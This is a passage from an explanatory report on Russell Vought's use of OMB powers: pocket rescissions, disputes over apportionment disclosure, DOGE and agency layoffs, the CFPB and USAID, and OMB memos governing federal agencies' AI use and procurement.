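People need to see the apportionments to check such figures. In 2019 the public could not read the footnotes OMB used to freeze aid to Ukraine. In 2022 Congress ordered OMB to post every apportionment on a public website within two business days, but OMB took the site down in March 2025. Vought told the appropriations committees that posting the documents would disclose sensitive and "predecisional" information.

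Two watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and Protect Democracy, sued. Vought argued that apportionments are part of the executive's deliberations because OMB can revise them at any time. But apportionments also bind agencies, and an official who spends more than the released amount breaks the law. Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled on 21 July that Congress could require OMB to disclose how it was apportioning public money. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling in August, and OMB restored the apportionment website.

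The documents that reappeared showed that OMB made some money available only under a spending plan agreed between the agency and OMB. Vought had called for something similar in his Project 2025 chapter, where he urged the next director to use apportionment aggressively.

### The 2025 rescission law

Vought also used the method the Impoundment Control Act plainly allows. On 3 June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion. About $8.3 billion of it was foreign aid, which the administration was already dismantling along with USAID. The other $1.1 billion was two years of funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supports public radio and television stations. Recipients were counting on this money, unlike most of the leftover funds in the 2018 request.

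The House passed the bill by two votes. In the Senate, Vice President JD Vance broke ties to bring it to the floor, and Republicans dropped a $400 million cut to a programme against AIDS. Collins, who complained that OMB had not said exactly what it would cut, voted no along with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. The bill passed 51 to 48, and Trump signed it on 24 July with about $9 billion in cuts.

The sum was small, but the law upset the way Congress makes spending deals. An ordinary funding bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the majority has to make concessions to the minority. But a party could now agree to fund something to win those votes, then cancel the funding months later with a simple majority. Vought told reporters in July that the appropriations process "has to be less bipartisan". Democrats asked why they should bargain at all, and the dispute contributed to that autumn's shutdown.

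### The first pocket rescission

Vought thought he did not need even a simple majority. He said on television in June 2025 that the 1974 act allowed "pocket rescissions", by which the president could keep savings without Congress passing a bill. On 6 August, GAO tried to prevent this by publishing *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?*, which concluded that the tactic was not allowed.

On 29 August the White House asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The largest part was $3.2 billion for USAID's development work. Another $838 million was for peacekeeping, $521 million for dues to international organisations, and $322 million for a fund that promotes democracy abroad.

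The timing of the request mattered more than its contents, because the money would expire before OMB had to release it. The money expired on 30 September, 32 days after the request, but the law let OMB hold it for 45 days, until 13 October, or later if Congress took a recess. The money would therefore be lost even if Congress rejected the request or never voted on it. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, called it the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years.

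The White House argues that the act does not expressly prohibit such a request, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Paoletta pointed to this gap in 2018. It lets OMB argue that it is obeying the law on each day until the money expires and can no longer be released.

GAO relies on a different clause, which says that money proposed for rescission must be made available unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it. GAO argues that the hold is an exception to that rule, meant to give Congress time to decide, and so cannot be used to take the decision away from Congress. This seems the better reading. If OMB were right, a president would have no reason to send a request early in the year and risk losing the vote, and the act's fast-track procedure would be pointless. OMB's best argument is that Congress could have written a deadline into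 the act but never has.

Collins called the request a clear violation of the law. Other Republicans objected too, but Congress did not act before the money expired, and the dispute went to the courts.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In August 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against aid groups that had been suing over frozen foreign aid since February. The court wrote that only the comptroller general, the head of GAO, could sue over impoundments. It then issued a revised opinion without that statement, which left open whether others could sue, according to Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026).

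After the pocket rescission, district judge Amir Ali ordered the administration on 3 September to spend about $4 billion of the money by the end of the month unless Congress cancelled the funding. At the administration's request, the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order on 26 September, with the three liberal justices dissenting.

In a short unsigned order, the majority ruled mainly on the grounds that the government had "made a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act barred this kind of lawsuit, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the aid groups. The justices added that the order "should not be read as a final determination on the merits".

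The Court gave a preliminary view that these plaintiffs probably could not use this route. It did not decide whether a pocket rescission is legal or whether the 1974 act is constitutional. Some accounts have gone further, including Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026), which said the Court had ruled that the administration had the right to cancel the money. The distinction made little practical difference to the aid groups because the deadline passed four days later, a point Justice Elena Kagan made in her dissent. A year later the case was still before the appeals court.

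The majority's first reason is odd because Vought and his allies say the Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional, yet the administration won by arguing that the act protects it from lawsuits. If only GAO can sue, the law Congress wrote to stop impoundment would leave the people who lose the money with fewer remedies than they might have had without it.

### The second pocket rescission

On Friday 25 September 2026 the White House again asked Congress to cancel expiring funds, this time about $810 million in 11 accounts, five days before the money expired and with the House away until after the midterm elections. The 45 days Congress has to consider such a request would not end until 9 November at the earliest. On the day of the request, OMB sent a letter reapportioning the accounts so that agencies could not spend the money.

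According to Roll Call, the largest cut was $567 million from refugee resettlement programmes, which the administration said it no longer needed because fewer migrants were crossing the southern border illegally. Other cuts included $70 million for exchanges with foreign students and faculty, $56 million for housing advice, $28 million for health research and $25 million for the education of migrant students. The administration called the health research wasteful or duplicative, and said the housing programme had wrongly focused on diversity.

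The sum was about a sixth of the previous year's, but nearly all of it was for domestic spending. That made it a harder test of Vought's theory, because the Supreme Court had relied partly on the president's authority over foreign affairs. Domestic grants also go to recipients in many states, each with its own senators.

Collins accused OMB of having "intentionally withheld these funds for months" so that it could cancel them at the end, and DeLauro made the same charge. The housing counselling programme gives the charge some support. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit that names Vought as a defendant, says the request took $56.1 million of the $57.5 million that Congress had provided for the programme. The department's call for applications for the 2025 grants was dated 26 March 2026. Six months later, it had not awarded the money,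 which about 175 organisations were expecting to share. However, the complaint is one side's account, and a slow agency could have caused the same delay without any plan to cancel the funds.

GAO repeated its position on 29 September in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a letter to congressional leaders. It wrote that withholding money past its expiry is illegal "regardless of size". It based this on the act's wording and history, Supreme Court precedent and Congress's constitutional power over spending, and took no view on the programmes' merits.

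Vought answered on X that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and made its legal assessments according to "whether Democrats are in the White House". A 2021 case appears to support him, because GAO found that Joe Biden's pause in border wall spending was a lawful programmatic delay, two years after OMB had given a similar excuse for holding up aid to Ukraine. But GAO's record on this question has been consistent. It rejected pocket rescissions in 2018, long before this dispute, and in 2022, with Biden in office, it cleared Trump's OMB over the State Department's aid.

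### Republicans object, and the Senate does nothing

Several Republican senators agreed or nearly agreed with GAO. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said a pocket rescission was "almost the same thing" as a line-item veto, a power to strike single items from a spending law, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in 1998. John Curtis of Utah said the job belonged to Congress. Murkowski wanted to change the 1974 act rather than rely on "just hoping for a good decision out of the court". Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations* (2026) also quoted John Kennedy of Louisiana, who thought Congress should have cut the spending itself but was glad that Vought was doing it, since Congress had not.

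The majority leader, John Thune, took a middle position. He told Freking that many Republicans agreed with some of the cuts, but that he expected litigation over the process. The tactic works largely because a senator who dislikes the method may still like the result, and nobody has to vote for either.

On 30 September, Murray and Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, tried to pass a bill that would have cancelled the new request and barred any future one within 90 days of the money's expiry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Dems Will Attempt to Stop Trump*. With hours left, they needed unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ron Johnson, a Republican from Wisconsin, objected, saying that all spending should come down, the law was vague and the Supreme Court would probably have to settle the matter, as Talking Points Memo's *Republican Senator Greenlights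 Russ Vought’s Latest Impoundment* reported. The Senate then left Washington until after the elections.

Collins said she was considering language against pocket rescissions in the 2027 spending bills. Murray was sceptical because Democrats had proposed such language before and Republicans had blocked it.

### The new lawsuits

Those losing the money sued within days, without waiting for Congress. The plaintiffs were housing groups, an association of education grantees and a coalition of states including California, Maine and Michigan, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026).

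The housing groups got the first result late on 30 September, when Judge Jia Cobb suspended that night's deadline for their $56 million. Hood-Nuño (2026), in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*, quoted Cobb as "not presently in a position to grant or deny" what the groups wanted. She did not want them to lose the money permanently while she considered their request. A pocket rescission works because the money expires before anyone can rule on it. Cobb's order removes that advantage without deciding who is right.

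All these plaintiffs face the obstacle that stopped the aid groups, because the Supreme Court's first reason did not depend on foreign policy. The housing groups have tried to avoid it by making a free speech claim as well as one under the budget law. They argue that the administration punished them for their views on diversity. A court could accept the free speech claim without deciding who may enforce the Impoundment Control Act, but that ruling would protect these grants and would not affect the pocket rescission itself.

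GAO could avoid the obstacle because the act lets its head sue. No GAO lawsuit over either request was publicly known by early December 2026. Gene Dodaro, who ran the agency through the 2025 disputes, finished his fifteen-year term in December 2025, and the president nominates his permanent successor. GAO also has reason to be careful, because its only previous suit ended without a ruling and a loss could take away its power to sue again.

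### December 2026

Congress must pass another funding bill by 11 December or parts of the government will shut down for the third time this year. It has not finished a full set of the 12 annual bills. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the most likely outcome was a stopgap lasting into February or March. The White House has suggested 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February. The White House also wants extra money for defence, including Trump's Golden Dome missile shield.

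Thune has begun preparing a larger package that would add the annual defence policy bill and perhaps limits on attacking Iran (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). DeLauro opposes the package, saying "No way" in an interview because she feared that the extra items would sink the funding deal (Rosenberg 2026, *Quote of the Day*). A short stopgap would also postpone the 2027 bills in which Collins hoped to restrict pocket rescissions, and by then the House will have changed hands.

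Democrats won the House in November, and Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become speaker on 3 January. Their committee chairs will be able to subpoena Vought's testimony and OMB's records. They could ask when OMB decided to cancel the refugee and housing money, and whether it told agencies to withhold the money before then. But Vought refused to testify in 2019, and House Democrats chose not to go to court over it.

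The House might also sue over the money itself. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that it could sue over Trump's transfers of money to the border wall, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision after Biden took office and the dispute had lapsed.

A ban on pocket rescissions would have to pass the Senate and get Trump's signature or survive his veto. Democrats' best chance is probably to bargain the way Vought spent years urging Republicans to, by attaching the ban to a funding bill that Trump needs and being willing to let the government shut down if he refuses.

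## How has he changed federal agencies, their staff and their use of AI?

An administration can shrink an agency by withholding its money or by removing the people who would spend it. In early 2025 the most visible push to remove staff came from DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, which sent small teams into agencies to cancel contracts, take over computer systems and dismiss employees.

### How far did he direct DOGE?

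ProPublica concluded that Vought guided DOGE more than the public knew. The best evidence comes from the CFPB, where emails and depositions show DOGE staff taking orders from him as they disabled the agency's website and chose whom to fire.

There is weaker evidence that Vought guided DOGE's cuts elsewhere. A former OMB branch chief could not imagine that DOGE had found "all these little parts of the government" without his help. One of them was the US Institute of Peace, a nonprofit that Congress funds to prevent conflicts abroad. The branch chief was guessing, but Vought did ask OMB staff on 12 February how to eliminate the institute, and Trump ordered cuts to it a few days later. Michelle Martin, an official at Citizens for Renewing America, said that DOGE was "underneath the OMB" and that Vought had directed much of what Musk targeted. Martin had reason to give Vought credit, since he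 founded the group. She was also wrong that DOGE was under OMB, because Trump's order creating DOGE had its head report to the White House chief of staff.

The timing also suggests that Vought was not in charge throughout. Musk boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper" three days before the Senate confirmed Vought, although the two men had been talking since November. Vought also complained that DOGE cancelled items OMB wanted to keep, which would be strange if he had been choosing all the targets. An administration official who had worked with both men said Vought had "the benefit of Elon softening everyone up". Vought probably directed DOGE at the CFPB, suggested some targets elsewhere, and took advantage of the fear Musk created.

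Musk left at the end of May 2025. Stancil, Scoffield and Lewis (2026) argue in *DOGE Lives On Through Russell Vought* that Vought then "quietly institutionalized" the cuts. They write for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the administration, but Vought had indeed been working on a more formal version of the cuts since his first month.

### Layoffs and the return of Schedule F

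On 11 February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to prepare for large "reductions in force", the government's term for layoffs. Vought and Charles Ezell, the acting head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sent instructions on 26 February. They called the government "costly, inefficient, and deeply in debt" and gave agencies until 13 March to plan a first round of cuts, starting with work that no law required. A second plan, for reorganising each agency permanently, was due on 14 April. The instructions exempted the armed forces, law enforcement and immigration enforcement.

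Unions, charities and cities sued. Judge Susan Illston in San Francisco blocked the plans in May, reasoning that a president needs Congress's help to reorganise the government on that scale. The Supreme Court lifted her order on 8 July because it thought the administration would probably show that the executive order and the memo were lawful. The Court expressed no view on any agency's plan, so opponents had to challenge the cuts one agency at a time.

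Most of those who left the government in 2025 were not laid off. In November, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said about 317,000 people would leave during the year and 68,000 would join. Roughly 154,000 had accepted offers to resign and stay on the payroll for some months. OPM made the first of those offers in January, before Vought took office, so the largest part of the reduction is hard to attribute to him.

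Vought is more clearly responsible for Schedule F, the job category he tried to introduce at OMB in 2020. Trump revived it on his first day back in office under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and OPM completed the rule in February 2026. OPM estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 jobs, or 2 percent of the workforce. Officials in those jobs lose the right to appeal to an independent board if they are fired. OPM argues that managers need this power to remove people who perform badly or obstruct the president's policies, and its rule forbids firing them for their politics. Critics reply that the ban means little if the person fired has no outside body to appeal to. The president has to choose the positions in a further order, so the rule alone did not reclassify anyone.

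### The autumn 2025 shutdown

Agencies normally send staff home without pay during a shutdown and bring them back afterwards. On 24 September 2025, a week before funding ran out, OMB told agencies to consider permanent layoffs in programmes that would lose their funding and did not match the president's priorities. Senate Democrats still refused to pass a funding bill without more money for health care, and the government shut down on 1 October.

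Within two days Vought had paused or cancelled $26 billion for projects in Democratic states. About $18 billion of it was for a rail tunnel and a subway line in New York. He said he was holding that money to check for unconstitutional diversity rules. Most of the rest was for clean energy. Trump shared an AI-generated video of Vought as the Grim Reaper. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration had denied some energy grantees equal protection by singling out states that had voted against Trump.

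On 10 October Vought posted that the layoffs had begun, and agencies sent notices to more than 4,000 people, most of them at the Treasury and the health department. He said he expected the total to pass 10,000 and called the shutdown a chance to close parts of the bureaucracy. The unions argued that a lapse in funding only suspends an agency's work and does not abolish it, and that the administration was punishing programmes it associated with Democrats. Illston halted the layoffs on 15 October and extended her order on 28 October.

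The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November required agencies to withdraw the layoff notices and provide back pay, and it barred further layoffs until 30 January 2026. Vought had used the shutdown to put pressure on Democrats, but the funding bill needed some of their votes in the Senate, and reversing the layoffs helped secure them.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to protect people from predatory mortgages, hidden fees and similar abuses. The Federal Reserve funds it, up to a legal cap, so it does not depend on annual appropriations. Vought says this makes the bureau unaccountable, and that its staff use financial law as a weapon against small lenders. The first complaint is odd coming from him, because it relies on Congress's power over spending, which he wants presidents to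 be able to override.

The bureau's defenders reply that Congress funded it outside the appropriations process so that banks could not lobby to cut their regulator's budget, and that other bank regulators are funded the same way. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024 by seven votes to two. Defenders also point to the nearly $20 billion that the bureau's work has returned to consumers, and to $5 billion in penalties. They say that if Vought thinks the bureau should not exist, he should ask Congress to repeal the law that created it.

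Trump made Vought acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 7 February 2025. Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for now, since it already had $711.6 million. He closed the headquarters and on 10 February told employees to "stand down from performing any work task". He and Mark Paoletta, who became the bureau's chief legal officer, dropped investigations and froze cases, including some against JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Capital One. Rohit Chopra, the director under Biden, said Vought had put the bureau "in a coma".

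The employees' union sued, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered Vought to keep the bureau running and stop mass dismissals. An appeals court loosened her order on 11 April, allowing him to dismiss people after assessing whether the bureau needed them to perform its legal duties. Six days later he sent notices to about 1,480 of roughly 1,700 employees, or about 87 percent. Jackson blocked the dismissals the next day, doubting that anyone had assessed so many jobs so quickly.

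In August a panel of the appeals court ruled for Vought, two to one. It held that staff had to bring employment complaints through the civil service system, and that the plaintiffs had not identified a single final decision to close the bureau that a court could review. ProPublica called the layoff plan "the final blow" to the bureau. The ruling never took effect, and in December the full appeals court threw it out and agreed to hear the case again.

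By then Vought had another way to try to close the bureau, which did not depend on winning the layoffs case. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the Federal Reserve had been running losses since 2022. In November 2025 the administration argued that "earnings" meant profits, so the bureau had nothing to draw on and would run out of money early in 2026. Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December, and in January Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $145 million.

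Federal law also limits how long an acting official can serve, and Vought was nearing the limit. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, one of Vought's subordinates at OMB, as permanent director. An acting director may stay while a nomination is pending and for 210 days after the Senate returns it. The Senate returned Levenbach's nomination on 3 January 2026 without confirming him, so the nomination extended Vought's time at the bureau to 1 August.

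In June, Trump picked a more serious candidate to lead the CFPB, its former No. 2, Brian Johnson (Berry, *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*, 2026). Johnson's appointment could bring back more active rulemaking and supervision, according to Wolak's *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (2026), but the Senate had not acted on his nomination by mid-July.

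That month the bureau and the union agreed to suspend the mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a director, and a judge approved the deal, as Berry reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026). A confirmed director would be free to try again. Williams reported in *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before leaving* (2026) that Vought was due to testify to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 July, his first testimony as head of the bureau. The law calls for the director to appear before Congress twice a year, and Vought had been in the job for 17 months.

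Paoletta took over as acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau when Vought's term ended on 1 August, according to *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (Berry, 2026). Vought failed to abolish the bureau, but he stopped much of its work for a year and a half and left his closest ally in charge.

### Closing USAID

Vought met less resistance at USAID. At the February meeting where he asked about the Institute of Peace, career staff proposed halving the $7 billion or more that the government spent each year on humanitarian aid. Vought wanted to cut spending as close to zero as possible. He argued that buying mosquito nets to prevent malaria abroad did not make Americans safer or more prosperous. When an official warned him that deeper cuts would mean more deaths, he replied, "You could say that about any of these cuts." ProPublica's account of the meeting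 relies on unnamed people familiar with it.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, ran USAID for the next six months. He cancelled more than 80 percent of its programmes and moved most of what was left to the State Department. On 29 August, the day of the first pocket rescission, he announced that Vought would "oversee the closeout of an agency that long ago went off the rails". By then Vought had little left to decide, and he was acting head only until November, when Eric Ueland, another OMB official, took over. Congress had established USAID in law and never voted to abolish it.

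### Rules on AI

As budget director, Vought also signs OMB's directives to agencies, and four of them concern AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, describes such memos as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. All four carry out laws or presidential orders, so they show what Trump's administrations wanted more than what Vought thinks. Vought has no well-known public position on AI. When the White House (2025) announced two of the memos, Lynne Parker, a White House science adviser, and Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, explained them rather than Vought.

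The first is M-21-06, OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which Vought signed on 17 November 2020. It covers how agencies regulate AI in the private sector. They must avoid a "precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, and should compare its risks with those of whatever it would replace. If an AI system makes an activity safer, the rules should presumably permit it. OMB listed ten principles, including public participation, fairness and safety, and suggested alternatives to regulation such as pilot programmes and voluntary frameworks. It also told agencies they could sometimes use their powers against inconsistent state laws.

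The other three memos concern the government's own AI. Vought signed two on 3 April 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI. M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires each agency to name a chief AI officer, publish a yearly list of its AI uses and write a policy on generative AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to benefits. OMB presumes that many uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers and screening job applicants.

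Agencies had a year to adopt seven practices for these uses:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone who did not help develop it
- monitor it for harm once it is running
- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

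An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, though small, temporary pilots are exempt. A chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them. These rules do not apply to national security systems.

Much of this comes from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), the Biden-era memo that the new one replaced. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memo merged the old one's separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the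 changes "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* took a similar view.

The new memo keeps parts of M-24-10 but drops some protections for people affected by AI-assisted decisions. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people harmed by such decisions, let them opt out in favour of a human where practicable, and look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The new memo has no general duty to notify people or let them opt out, and it refers more narrowly to "unlawful discrimination".

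Whether AI counts as high-impact also depends on how agencies read the words "principal basis" in Vought's memo. In August 2026 OPM told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Vought's memo allows that reading if a person makes the decision on other grounds. But a recruiter who sees only the candidates that software ranked highest may rely on the software more than the paperwork shows.

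M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how federal agencies buy AI. Agencies should favour American products and avoid contracts that make it expensive to change supplier. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must be able to keep testing what they buy, using data the vendor has not seen, and contracts for high-impact uses must follow the seven practices. The memo does not cover common products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

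Vought signed the last of the four, M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models that agencies buy must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

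Agencies had to write these principles into new contracts at once and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, a vendor must provide its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may ask for more, such as political bias test results or the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

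OMB's memo sets no test or minimum score for deciding whether a model is neutral, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and before they use an option to extend them.
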